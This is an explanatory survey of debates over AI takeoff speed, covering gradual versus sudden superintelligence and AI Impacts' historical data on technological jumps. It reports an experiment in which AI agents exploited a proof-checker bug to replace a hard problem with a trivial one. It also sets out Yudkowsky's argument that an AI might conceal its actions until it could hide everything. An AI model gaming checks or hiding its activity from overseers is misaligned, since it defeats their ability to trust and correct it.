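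We can set a lower bound on a superintelligence's abilities, although we can't model one directly any more than a chess beginner can predict a grandmaster's moves. Epoch AI does this by modeling a billion AIs, each only as good as the best human experts. If they could build molecular nanotechnology within a few years, a billion smarter AIs could too, by whatever method. Drexler's computer made of sliding rods is a similar lower bound.

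Even if the billion experts would fail, a superintelligence might succeed by a method none of them would think of. Epoch AI accepts this but says a negative result would at least show which abilities the disagreement depends on.

The third step is also much easier for some technologies than for others. Binder could calculate how long solar panels take to generate the energy used to make them, because the panels already exist. The time needed to develop a molecular assembler depends on chemical reactions that nobody has tested, as Smalley complained to Drexler in 2003. A researcher could still give a range and find out which experiments would narrow it. But the list can include only technologies that someone has already imagined.

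## Will superintelligence come by steps or by a jump?

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Forecasters disagree about how long this will take, and even more about what will come before it. If AI improves by steps, weaker systems will change the world before a superintelligence exists, and people will have a chance to study them and correct mistakes. If superintelligence comes by a jump, there may be no weaker version to learn from.

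### Weaker versions first

Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated this question on a blog in 2008. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (Alexander, 2022) recounts that Hanson expected something like the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Many people would invent many things over decades, and nobody could name the day the world changed. Yudkowsky expected AI to go from human level to superintelligence in anything from a few hours to a few years.

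Hanson expected rapid change. He had estimated that the economy's doubling time fell about 250-fold when farming began and 60-fold when industry did. A similar change today would cut a doubling time of 15 years to somewhere between three weeks and three months. But he thought the whole economy would speed up together, without one project leaving everyone else behind. A single AI project that could outdo all its competitors combined would be strong evidence against him. He also expected the first human-level AIs to be computer copies of human brains, which now looks unlikely because machine learning has advanced much faster than brain copying.

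Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, made the case for steps again in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*, without relying on copied brains. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) quote his basic argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Before anyone has an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably have a slightly worse one.
2. The slightly worse AI would already transform the world, with almost as much effect on economic growth and military power.
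3. Therefore the incredibly intelligent AI will arrive in a world that weaker AI has already transformed.

The first step in the argument relies on competition. If many people are trying to build something, and a slightly worse version is easier to build and almost as useful, someone will probably build the worse version first. Christiano applied this to AI investment. If a company can raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to raise half as much six months earlier to train a weaker AI that would still transform the world.

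Christiano also proposed a test. He predicted that world output, which now doubles about every 25 years, would complete a doubling within four years before it first doubled within one. Yearly growth would then rise from about 3 percent to around 19 percent for a few years before reaching 100 percent. The order matters because any four-year period that contains a one-year doubling also counts as a four-year doubling.

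Christiano expected AI to have large effects sooner than his opponents did, so the usual name for his view, "slow takeoff", is misleading. He gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance. He would be wrong if world output doubled in one year without first doubling over four years, but by then it would be too late to prepare.

### Four routes beyond human level

Genewein and colleagues describe four ways in which AI might go from AGI to superintelligence, and expect progress on several at once.

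- **Scaling.** Developers keep adding computing power, data and larger models. This is the only route for which forecasters have past data to extend. Each system might not even need to become cleverer, since millions of human-level AIs running many times faster than people would arguably amount to a superintelligence.
- **A new paradigm.** Researchers replace the present way of building AI with something fundamentally different, such as a new kind of network or a new way of training it. Genewein and colleagues consider the effects of this nearly impossible to predict.
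- **Groups of AIs.** Many AGIs divide up the work, as people do in a company. A human chief executive can't talk to every employee, so a large company needs layers of managers, but an AI chief executive might manage without them. Nobody knows how much a group gains if all its members are copies of one model.
- **Recursive self-improvement.** AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the research better.

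Self-improvement doesn't always require a new design. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Its neural network suggested moves, a search program looked ahead and found better ones, and training taught the network to suggest those in future, so the next search started from better suggestions. The program came to play far better than humans, though its design stayed the same.

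Developers may find it hard to tell whether a self-improving system is really getting better, because most research, unlike a game, has no clear winner. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents had to prove mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one. Others copied the trick, though some protested and tried to warn the organisers. A system that trained itself on scores from a checker like this would mostly learn to cheat.

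Scaling and group work would probably proceed by steps, since people have to pay for the extra chips. A new paradigm could bring a jump, and self-improvement could lead to either steps or a jump. Genewein and colleagues also list several obstacles, including a shortage of good training data and the rising cost of computing, but they leave open how much each would slow progress.

### The intelligence explosion

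The idea that self-improvement leads to a jump goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. In 1965 he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He thought such a machine would probably appear before the end of the twentieth century.

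The date was wrong, but that doesn't affect the argument, which depends on each improvement making the next one easier to find. Alexander imagines Elon Musk replacing his brain with a computer he can edit. If Musk takes a year to find a change that raises his IQ by one point, the next point might take longer, because he has already found the easiest improvement, or less time, because he is now slightly smarter. An intelligence explosion happens only if the gain in intelligence outweighs the growing difficulty. If AI systems did all of AI research as well as the best people, and in much greater numbers, but progress did not speed up, that would be strong evidence against Good's argument.

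Yudkowsky illustrated the argument with a mind that ran a million times faster than ours, which would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. He asked whether such minds would still need eighteen months to develop the next generation of computer chips. They would have to wait for factories and experiments, so they would not develop chips a million times faster. But Yudkowsky is right that a trend measured while people did the research might not hold once something else does it.

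### The evidence from evolution

Yudkowsky's main evidence for a jump is the difference between chimpanzees and people. In his comments on Christiano's essay, he estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of our "brain tech" but nowhere near 10 percent of our effect on the world. Natural selection shaped human brains for tasks such as chipping hand axes and outwitting other people, yet the same brains later designed nuclear reactors. Because evolution adds a few genes at a time, Yudkowsky argues that some fairly small change to a chimpanzee-like brain must open up a huge range of abilities at once, and that AI developers might come across a similar one.

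Christiano replied that evolution wasn't selecting for skill at science. Being a little better at designing technology did little for a chimpanzee's survival, so an easy improvement in that ability could go unused for millions of years. AI developers want useful machines, so they would adopt such an improvement as soon as they could, while their systems were still weak in other ways. Alexander compares evolution to a company that makes excellent products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When the company finally sets one up, sales leap, but only because it had neglected them before.

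This is a good reply, and it persuaded Alexander to give the chimpanzee comparison less weight, but it doesn't refute the comparison entirely. Yudkowsky answered that humans still prove that a design with such broad abilities exists, whatever evolution was selecting for. But we can infer very little from a single case about how often developers should expect such a change, or how quickly they would notice it.

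The two also disagreed about how suddenly self-improvement would begin. Christiano argued that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky answered with a comparison to nuclear reactors, where the important number is how many new fissions each fission causes on average. Two reactors could have almost identical designs, but if that number is 0.999 in one and 1.001 in the other, after 10,000 generations the first reaction will be about 22,000 times weaker and the second about 22,000 times stronger. Yudkowsky therefore thought that AI that is mediocre at improving itself might come only a month, or even an hour, before AI that is great at it.

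Alexander doubts the comparison, because a reactor loses neutrons all the time, while an AI that finds an improvement can keep it. The history of the first reactor also suggests that people can sometimes predict a sudden change. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago built it layer by layer in 1942 and measured the neutrons as it grew. They used these measurements to predict which layer would make the reaction sustain itself. They could do this because they knew from theory what to measure. AI researchers have no such theory, so a smooth curve may be rising towards a threshold they don't know about.

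Yudkowsky's view would look much weaker if AIs with the full range of human abilities did a large share of the world's work for several years and still needed people to make the next advance. He expects such a period to be very short or never to happen.

### A simpler algorithm

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, also expects a jump, but he doesn't think it requires self-improvement. He argued in 2025 that language models will never become superintelligent, and that researchers will eventually discover a completely different algorithm that works more like the human brain. He thinks the brain's method of learning must be fairly simple, because the human genome holds only about 750 megabytes of information, and much of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, consists of roughly similar units repeated about a hundred million times. Yet people used the same kind of brain to invent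 farming, computers and space rockets.

Byrnes thinks most of the difficulty will come before the new algorithm does anything impressive. Language models reach useful abilities quickly by imitating human writing. A brain-like AI would have to work things out for itself, as AlphaZero did. By the time it could do serious intellectual work, it would need very little further development to surpass us. He guesses that the last stretch would take up to thirty person-years of research and zero to two calendar years. He also thinks that a single gaming graphics card could train such an AI to human level. If so, tens of thousands of groups around the world could build one, and governments could not control it by watching large data centres.

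The graphics card estimate is the most doubtful part. The brain has perhaps 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Storing one byte for each would take 100 terabytes, about 3,000 times the memory of a top gaming card. Byrnes could still be right if an AI needs only a small fraction of that detail, but nobody has shown that this is enough.

A follower of Christiano would also ask why nobody has found such a powerful algorithm already. Byrnes answers that people sometimes overlook valuable ideas for years, as they did with Bitcoin and wheeled suitcases. He adds that a smooth takeoff needs its own bottleneck, one that lets an AI become impressive but takes years to fix before it can become superhuman, and he can't see what that would be. One possible answer is that developers will use AI's advantages in speed and copying early to make up for its weaknesses, so those advantages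 won't all arrive together at the end.

Byrnes makes a falsifiable prediction that language models will never found a company and build it up to a billion dollars of yearly revenue without human help. He also wrote that imitation naturally limits them to existing human knowledge, which already looks doubtful. Genewein and colleagues list, among AI's recent achievements, a proof about the equations of fluid flow and a proof of a conjecture about quantum computers. Both results were new, although mathematics is unusually easy to check compared with running a company.

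### Looking for something to bet on

In the autumn of 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky spent days in online chat trying to find predictions they disagreed on. The obvious one was world output, which Yudkowsky expected to keep growing at about its usual rate until a superintelligence killed everyone. He thought that laws and bureaucracy would keep weaker AIs from having much effect on the economy, as they already limit house building and immigration. According to Alexander, he was serious when he said that AI might destroy the world before the average person could buy a self-driving car.

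Yudkowsky gave another reason why weaker AIs might leave little trace. An AI that could hide only 95 percent of what it was doing would have good reason to wait until it could hide everything before acting. Its behaviour might then change suddenly even though its abilities had risen smoothly. Both reasons weaken Christiano's test, because slow adoption or deception could prevent a four-year doubling even if the technology itself improved by steps.

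They also interpret the past differently. In a discussion of AlphaGo with Cotra and Yudkowsky, for example, Christiano calculated that Go programs had been gaining about 200 rating points a year, and that a later version of AlphaGo was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. That was sixteen years of progress in about five. He had first estimated that AlphaGo was about five years ahead of schedule, but after allowing for better hardware and inflated ratings, his best guess was ten.

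Christiano accepted that this was a big jump, but pointed out that hardly anyone had been working on Go. He thought jumps become much rarer as a technology attracts more money, because rivals then find the intermediate improvements. He expected AI to develop like an industry, as computers and solar panels had. Yudkowsky compared it to a single invention, such as the Wright brothers' aeroplane or the atomic bomb. Christiano regarded the bomb as the most extreme plausible case, and noted that even the bomb took years and tens of billions of today's dollars.

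In November Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about EfficientZero, a new program that learned to play Atari games from only about two hours of play. Yudkowsky thought it might refute Christiano's view outright, since it seemed to need about a quarter as much data as its predecessor. Christiano replied that the previous two years had brought roughly fourfold and twofold improvements. At the average rate over all three years, a fourfold improvement is only about fourteen months of progress.

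The argument led Christiano to say what would change his mind before it was too late. Christiano and Yudkowsky record that he would regard his view as seriously challenged if a clever idea from a field with few researchers produced a major application of AI. For example, he would have been really surprised if EfficientZero had turned out to be crucial for robotics. He expected anything leading to transformative AI to attract far more work than language models did in 2021. Yudkowsky thought the decisive advance might well come from research that most people had neglected.

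So far, the evidence on this point fits Christiano's view better. The most capable AI systems come from one of the most crowded fields in the world, and they have improved a great deal without a sudden leap to superintelligence. But this is weaker evidence than it seems, because Yudkowsky also expected ordinary progress until the jump. Alexander remarks that people could not tell the two predicted worlds apart until the jump had killed them.

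This is the main reason the exchange led to few bets. Yudkowsky couldn't say when the jump would happen, and nobody could collect on a bet after the end of the world. For the years before the jump, both men extended the same trends. Yudkowsky often said only that some unexpected event would not surprise him, which is hard to score. They could have compared their forecasts over many such events, but they never agreed on a list. If Yudkowsky had given each of twenty events a 20 percent chance and Christiano had given each 5 percent, Yudkowsky would have expected about four to happen and Christiano only one.

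Christiano and Yudkowsky found one clear disagreement, about whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano eventually put the chance below 8 percent and Yudkowsky put it above 16. Two AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025. On this evidence alone, an observer who had trusted both forecasters equally should now trust Yudkowsky about twice as much as Christiano. But mathematical ability is only loosely connected to takeoff, and Christiano had said that a gold medal might come well before AI had massive effects on the economy.

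### Fast progress, slow effects

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, distinguishes the invention of new AI methods from the development of useful products and the adoption of those products across society. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the title doesn't mean that AI is unimportant. Invention can happen very quickly, they argue, but adoption takes decades because organisations have to change how they work and because mistakes can have serious consequences. One of their examples is a widely used program for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the developer's own tests but missed two thirds of cases when researchers checked it in a hospital.

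In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan take a position between expecting superintelligence to remake society and defending the status quo. They accept that AI is transformative and that its abilities will probably keep rising fast. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this would lead to superintelligence. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They argue that the effects on society will still depend mostly on how quickly people and institutions change.

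The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks this explanation understates AI's shortcomings. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) argues that AI has had limited economic effects because it still can't do most jobs. Companies hire people all the time, although it is hard to tell in advance who will be good. An AI as able as a person would be easier to hire, because it could read all of a company's files in minutes and the company could copy one that had already proved itself. Office workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so Patel thinks companies would spend trillions on such an AI. He put the AI companies' revenue at about a ten-thousandth of that level, but it was around $20 billion, which is closer to a thousandth.

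Patel is probably right that slow institutions don't explain most of a gap that large. His argument is weaker for hospitals, courts and banks, which can't simply hire whoever seems able and need someone to answer for mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor would have to reconsider if such institutions handed important decisions to AI within a year or two of it becoming good enough, and Patel would have to if AI could clearly do most office jobs and companies still didn't buy it.

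Slow adoption is compatible with either a gradual or a sudden takeoff. Yudkowsky agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that institutions will hold back weaker AIs, but he expects a superintelligence to act without waiting for permission.

### Climbing a tree to reach the Moon

Anyone who extrapolates from today's AI progress to superintelligence assumes that one leads to the other. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who criticised AI research from the 1960s, called this the first-step fallacy, a name he took from the linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. His brother Stuart compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the Moon.

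A monkey at the top of a 30-metre tree is nearer to the Moon by about one part in thirteen million. If it measured its height every minute as it climbed, it would see steady progress. But it can climb no higher than the top of the tree, and its measurements don't show how tall the tree is. Dreyfus was right about the AI of his own time. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could do. Simon's kind of program, which followed human-written rules, did well on puzzles but then made little progress with everyday life. Most of today's systems descend from neural networks, a rival approach.

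The objection shows that measured progress doesn't guarantee a method will reach its goal, but it can't show that any particular method is a dead end. Dreyfus's usual sign of a dead end was early success on easy problems, followed by a stall on harder ones. Language models haven't stalled that way so far. The comparison with the monkey becomes less convincing each year that they go on to harder problems, although they could still stop short of superintelligence.

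Genewein and colleagues discuss a possible obstacle they call the abstraction barrier. Language models learn from concepts that people have already formed, and may be unable to form really new ones. The paper's authors think it very unlikely that a model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the scientific knowledge available before Newton, could reason its way to general relativity. Nobody can run this experiment properly, because far too little writing survives from before Newton. The recent proofs show that AI can find things nobody knew, but not that it can come up with an idea as new as force or gravity was. A model that formed such an idea from raw measurements would be good evidence that the barrier isn't real.

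### Learning on the job

Patel thinks the missing ability is a more ordinary one, learning on the job as people do. Today's models are mostly fixed once training ends. He describes a dinner at which a biologist said her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that a model could easily be trained to do that. Patel thought the researcher had missed the point, because each laboratory prepares its slides differently and every job includes hundreds of small tasks like this one. A human assistant learns them from a few words of correction, without anyone building a training program for each.

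He also sees evidence in the money AI companies spend on experts who create practice tasks for web browsers, spreadsheets and other common tools. If their models were about to learn such things on the job, Patel argues, most of this work would be pointless. He concedes that it can be cheaper to teach a common skill once than to have every copy learn it separately. He expected human-level learning on the job to take another five to ten years. Although he thinks today's models lack this essential ability, he expected it to arrive gradually rather than in a jump, with rival companies copying each advance.

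One reader replied that AI could shorten the wait. If the problem would take researchers another five to fifteen years at the present pace, AI that automated most of their programming might reduce that to between one and three. Patel finds it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn will discover how to build one that has it, but a researcher can discover how an ability works without having it. The reader also suggested that thousands of copies of an AI could work out together which skills they lacked, build the practice tasks themselves and retrain. Even if the copies needed a thousand times more examples than a person, they might still learn a new job sooner. This wouldn't work for skills that can't be practised many times, such as fighting a war.

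The simplest test of Patel's view would be to give a model an unfamiliar office job and correct it only in words, as a manager would. If after six months it did the job as well as an experienced employee, without any special training, he would be wrong about how far away this ability is.

### How long would a new paradigm take?

Even if language models are a dead end, superintelligence may not be far off. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander (2026) treats AI methods as a family tree. Today's chatbots all descend from the transformer of 2017, which descends from the deep learning of about 2010, which descends from the neural networks of the 1950s. Critics who say AGI needs a new paradigm usually mean that AGI will branch off somewhere along this line. Yann LeCun, who helped develop deep learning, thinks AGI may come from deep learning but not from language models. The psychologist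 Gary Marcus expects AGI to combine deep learning with something else.

Alexander then asks how long another advance of the same size would take. Like the AI Futures Project, he assumes that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. The transformer is nine years old, so there is an even chance of an equally important advance within nine years and a 25 percent chance within three. For an advance as important as deep learning, the figures are sixteen years and about five. Even someone who firmly believes that AGI will need a new paradigm should therefore take seriously the possibility of AGI by about 2030.

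This is a useful reply to people who assume that a new paradigm must be many decades away, but the numbers are very rough. The rule gives the chance of *some* advance as important as the transformer, which may not be the one AGI needs, or may not be enough by itself. Alexander thinks the growing number of AI researchers, and help from AI itself, will bring the next advance sooner than the rule suggests.

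The line between improving a paradigm and replacing it is also less clear than the dispute suggests. Genewein and colleagues report fairly broad agreement that the standard recipe isn't enough for AGI, and that researchers are trying to add missing abilities such as better memory and continual learning. Within the past year or so, the later stages of training have begun to use at least as much computing power as the original training on text. If developers keep replacing parts this way, the first AGI may descend from today's language models but have little in common with them.

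Alexander expects a new paradigm to continue the old trend. He says the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went mostly into scaling up, and companies now have the computers they need. If language models stopped improving, he thinks the companies would spend a few months trying ideas they already had, and progress would then resume where it had left off. Several years without progress, despite serious work on the alternatives, would be evidence against his view.

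Companies' existing computers could also produce a jump. If Byrnes is right that a better algorithm could reach human level on just a gaming graphics card, a company that discovered it would already own enough chips to run huge numbers of such AIs. Whether a new method would continue the trend or far exceed it depends on how much better it is than the old one, which nobody can measure before finding the method.

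## How often past technologies have jumped

Christiano and Yudkowsky argued largely from a few favourite cases, such as the Wright brothers and the atomic bomb. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, searched for jumps more systematically. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 historical trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages.

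### Measuring a jump in years

Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been improving by two units a year. A new invention now takes it to 800, a gain that would have taken a hundred years at the old rate. Five of those years have passed, so AI Impacts counts a jump of 95 years. If a trend is exponential, it does the same calculation with percentage growth.

The measure subtracts the years that have passed, so a century without progress followed by a century's worth all at once doesn't count as a jump, though people alive at the time would surely have seen it as one.

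The group calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and anything above that large. It calls a jump robust if a researcher judged the earlier trend clear enough that the new point lies well outside any plausible continuation. When a record is noisy or has only three or four points, the trend line is unreliable, and an ordinary improvement can appear to be decades ahead of it.

Of the 38 trends, 20 had at least one jump of more than ten years and 15 had a large one. But only ten events produced jumps that were both large and robust. On average, these jumps accounted for about 14 percent of the total progress in a trend.

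| Year | Event | What jumped | Years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| 1858 | The steamship *Great Eastern* | Ship size | about 400 |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
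| 1918 | Paris Gun | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | Explosive energy per weight | about 7,000 |
| 1957 | Intercontinental missile | Speed of sending a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| 1987 | A ceramic superconductor | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

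Some famous inventions are missing from the list. Penicillin, for example, caused no sudden drop in American deaths from syphilis. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, explains that the previous drug worked about as well for patients who took it, but was much more unpleasant.

The two AI trends in the study had no jump of ten years either. Chess programs improved so steadily between 1984 and 2018 that a 2008 result four years ahead of the trend stands out on the graph. AlexNet, the neural network whose success at recognising images in 2012 set off the boom in deep learning, was only a few years ahead of the trend. Chess provides much stronger evidence, because the image-recognition contest had only two earlier years of results to compare AlexNet with.

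### One invention, two answers

The atomic bomb was the biggest robust jump of the modern period. Gunpowder, in about the year 800, released roughly half as much energy per kilogram as TNT. The best chemical explosive of 1942 released 1.85 times as much as TNT, so energy per kilogram had grown by about 0.11 percent a year. The Nagasaki bomb released about 4,500 times as much energy per kilogram as TNT, even counting the weight of the whole bomb. At the earlier rate, that increase would have taken about 6,800 years. Other ways of drawing the earlier trend still give more than 3,000 years.

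However, explosive power initially cost more from an atomic bomb than from TNT. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that in 1946 the explosive power of a ton of TNT cost about $16,800 from an atomic bomb and $10,400 from TNT itself, in 2014 dollars. Including development costs raises the bomb's figure to $111,000.

These prices are rough. The figure for TNT comes from a 1920 budget hearing and leaves out the casing and the rest of a conventional bomb. The figure for the atomic bomb comes from a story about the flight to Nagasaki, in which an admiral asked the pilot, Charles Sweeney, what his bomb had cost and Sweeney guessed $25 million. Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, points out that one aircraft could carry an atomic bomb, while the same power in small bombs needed a fleet. So the cost of destroying a city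 may have fallen abruptly even though the cost of the explosive did not.

The size of the telegraph's jump in transatlantic message speed depends on the length of the message. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* uses a message of 140 characters, a length it describes as somewhat arbitrary. The first cable, which began working in 1858 and failed within weeks, took 16 hours to carry 98 words, or about six words an hour. A fast steamship crossed in about nine days, so a message longer than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

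A trend can also be smooth on the right measure and still surprise everyone. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives the example of an AI whose IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. Its IQ follows an exponential curve, so by AI Impacts' method it never jumps. But in its seventh year it goes from 73 to 219, from well below the average person to above everyone. Yudkowsky complains that people usually find out only afterwards which measure they should have plotted.

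### When the rate changes

A superconductor carries electricity with no resistance, but only below a certain temperature. The record temperature rose from 4 degrees above absolute zero in 1911 to 23 in 1973. Physicists thought the theory of superconductivity they had developed in 1957 ruled out anything above about 30. In 1986, Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller found a ceramic that superconducts at 35 degrees, and the next year a related ceramic raised the record to 93. At the average rate from 1911 to 1986, 0.41 degrees a year, that last increase would have taken 141 years.

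After the jump of 1987, the record rose faster, by 5.7 degrees a year. In several other cases, too, the new rate mattered more than the jump. The land speed record rose by 1.8 miles per hour each year until jet-powered cars raised the pace to 164, although no single record was ten years ahead of a straight line through the whole history. The number of books produced in western Europe doubled about every 104 years before the printing press was invented and every 43 years afterward.

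Grace counted 15 trends in which the rate of progress changed sharply, and in 14 of them a change coincided with a jump. If that pattern is real, anyone who sees a jump should expect more fast progress to follow. But the method creates some of the overlap. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains that the researchers generally don't recognise a faster trend until its third point. So if progress speeds up from one unit a year to twenty, the first year at the new pace counts as a jump of 19 years.

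Some jumps were followed by long periods without further progress. The Egyptians went from the 62-metre Pyramid of Djoser to the 146-metre Great Pyramid in about a century, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years. Shipbuilders took about forty years to build a ship larger than the *Great Eastern*.

### How far to trust the count

AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to jump. The group asked the public for examples, offered a reward for them, and searched the internet for pictures of abrupt graphs. It found that 32 percent of the trends had a large, robust jump. Because of how the trends were chosen, the researchers say this figure is roughly an upper limit for technology in general.

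How early a technology appears also depends on the curve used for the earlier trend. The researchers assumed that trends were linear or exponential unless they were very clearly something else. The size of British warships, which they used to judge the *Great Eastern*, fits neither shape well. It grew faster and faster, along a curve that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. Measured against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was 11 to 13 years early instead of 400.

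Records of old technologies are sparse. Two little-known cotton gins, from 1747 and 1788, seem to have made jumps of more than a thousand years each, but the researchers suspect that these jumps appear only because they lack data on earlier machines. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020), which covers one of the smooth cases, has carried a warning since 2023 that it contains uncorrected errors, though the group thinks its conclusion still holds.

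In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Sempere (2020) tried to avoid selection bias by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, whose editors presumably weren't thinking about jumps. Sempere judged that 12 of them, or 24 percent, had made a big jump at some point, and guessed that about four, or 8 percent, would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard.

The list is fairer, but the judgements were made much more quickly, mostly by reading each technology's Wikipedia article. A researcher from AI Impacts replied that the group had already studied eight of the 50. Sempere had marked nearly all of these eight as plausible big jumps, and AI Impacts had confirmed three. So 24 percent is probably too high, and nearer 10 percent seems a reasonable guess for large jumps that would survive a careful check.

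### What the jumps have in common

Four of the ten events set records for crossing the Atlantic, and two of these show how steady progress can produce a jump. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could reach about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner a few years later. Aeroplanes then got faster every year, but none could fly the roughly 1,600 miles across without stopping, so their speed had no effect on the Atlantic record. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the flight in 1919, they travelled about four times as fast as the best liner, and the record reflected sixteen years of improvement in aeroplanes all at once.

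The intercontinental missile had to make a jump for a similar reason. A missile coasts for most of its flight, like a thrown ball, so it can cover the distance only if it starts fast enough. Grace calculates that even the shortest Atlantic crossing requires about 7,000 knots. The previous record for crossing the Atlantic, set by an airliner, was under 300 knots.

Grace points out that someone watching rocket speeds rise in the early 1950s could have forecast this jump. The forecaster could have calculated the threshold from physics, as Fermi's team did for its reactor, but nobody can yet do this for AI.

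Other jumps needed a customer willing to pay for something extreme. Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed the *Great Eastern* to carry passengers to the Far East, but the demand never came, and it seems nobody ever filled its holds. The German army built the Paris Gun to frighten Parisians from 75 miles away. The gun fired small shells and was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. Engineers could perhaps have built such a gun years earlier if anyone had wanted one.

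### Do jumps happen where few people are trying?

These two failures fit Christiano's claim that jumps become rarer as more people work on a technology. Grace suggested something similar in 2015, that progress is smoother on the measures people care about most. If thousands of engineers want cheaper explosives, they will find and use every small improvement, so none will be left to arrive all at once. But easy improvements in how high a shell flies can go unmade for decades and then arrive together, if hardly anyone cares about height.

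The study provides some support. Sixteen of its trends measured a product feature that is useful but isn't the main point, such as the size of a ship. These averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. However, these counts include the doubtful jumps, and researchers are more likely to find jumps in features because features are easier to measure than value. Only three trends measured something close to overall value. None of them jumped, but the data were so poor that the researchers could easily have missed a jump. In 2020, Grace still listed the effect of effort as an open question.

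The printing press is a hard case because people obviously wanted books. AI Impacts doesn't count it as a robust jump, which Sempere found hard to believe. But the data has only one figure for every fifty or a hundred years, so it can't show what happened in the decades after 1450. If scribes were producing 50,000 manuscripts a year and each took six months, copying occupied 25,000 people. Even if the press was a jump, hardly any of them can have been looking for a way to replace copying by hand.

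So the printing press is consistent with the claim if the claim is about how much effort people put into improving a technology, rather than how much demand there was for it. That version is harder to test, because nobody recorded how many people in 1440 were trying to invent a faster way to copy books. After any jump, a defender could say that too few people had been trying.

The atomic bomb is harder to explain away. Armies had wanted stronger explosives for centuries, and chemists had worked hard on them. But there were no intermediate steps to find, because nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than any chemical reaction can. Physicists couldn't start on a fission bomb until they knew about fission, and heavy spending then produced the jump. AI Impacts' *What’s up with nuclear weapons?* argues that by the time anyone discovered such a bomb was possible, it was already worth an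 enormous investment.

Whether the jump in superconductors came from a busy field or a neglected one depends on whether the field is defined as superconductors or as superconducting oxides. Physicists had been searching for better superconductors for 75 years, but most of them were studying metals and alloys, while Bednorz and Müller had spent three years on oxides.

The cases support a narrower claim, that effort makes progress smoother when intermediate improvements exist and people are looking for them in the right places. Both conditions usually hold in a mature industry, but money alone doesn't guarantee them.

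### What this implies for AI

AI now attracts more money and talent than almost any technology in history, so on this evidence a jump should be unlikely on the measures that companies compete over, such as the cost of a given level of performance. A jump would be less surprising in an ability that nobody is trying to sell. An approach that few people are pursuing could also still produce a jump, as oxides did for superconductors. Byrnes expects a brain-like algorithm to do this for AI.

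AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* considers any particular large jump in technology quite unlikely, and calls the arguments that AGI is an exception "uncompelling, but not decisively so". A jump just as AI reaches human level is also less likely than a jump at some point in the field's history. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*, a summary of the debate between Christiano, Yudkowsky and others, reports that the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah thought the chance might be as low as 5 percent, before allowing for errors in his reasoning. Shah expected a jump from nuclear weapons because they relied on entirely new physics, and saw nothing comparable in AI.

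Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, objected to using such averages at all. He argued that people estimating what the first atomic bomb would do should have studied nuclear physics and spent little or no time on the first steam engine. That was good advice in 1940, when Frisch and Peierls had a theory to calculate with. We have no such theory of intelligence, so the historical average is probably worth using, though it is a weak guide.

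Measuring jumps in years also makes them look small in a fast-moving field. In the discussion of Sempere's estimate, one reader imagined a secret American AI project on the scale of the wartime atomic bomb programme. It would have cost about $1 trillion, 10,000 times as much as the largest known projects, which cost about $100 million. But the computing power used in AI was growing so quickly at the time that the project would have been slightly less than four years ahead of the trend, which AI Impacts would not count as even a moderate jump.

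## Do the abilities of AI models arrive smoothly?

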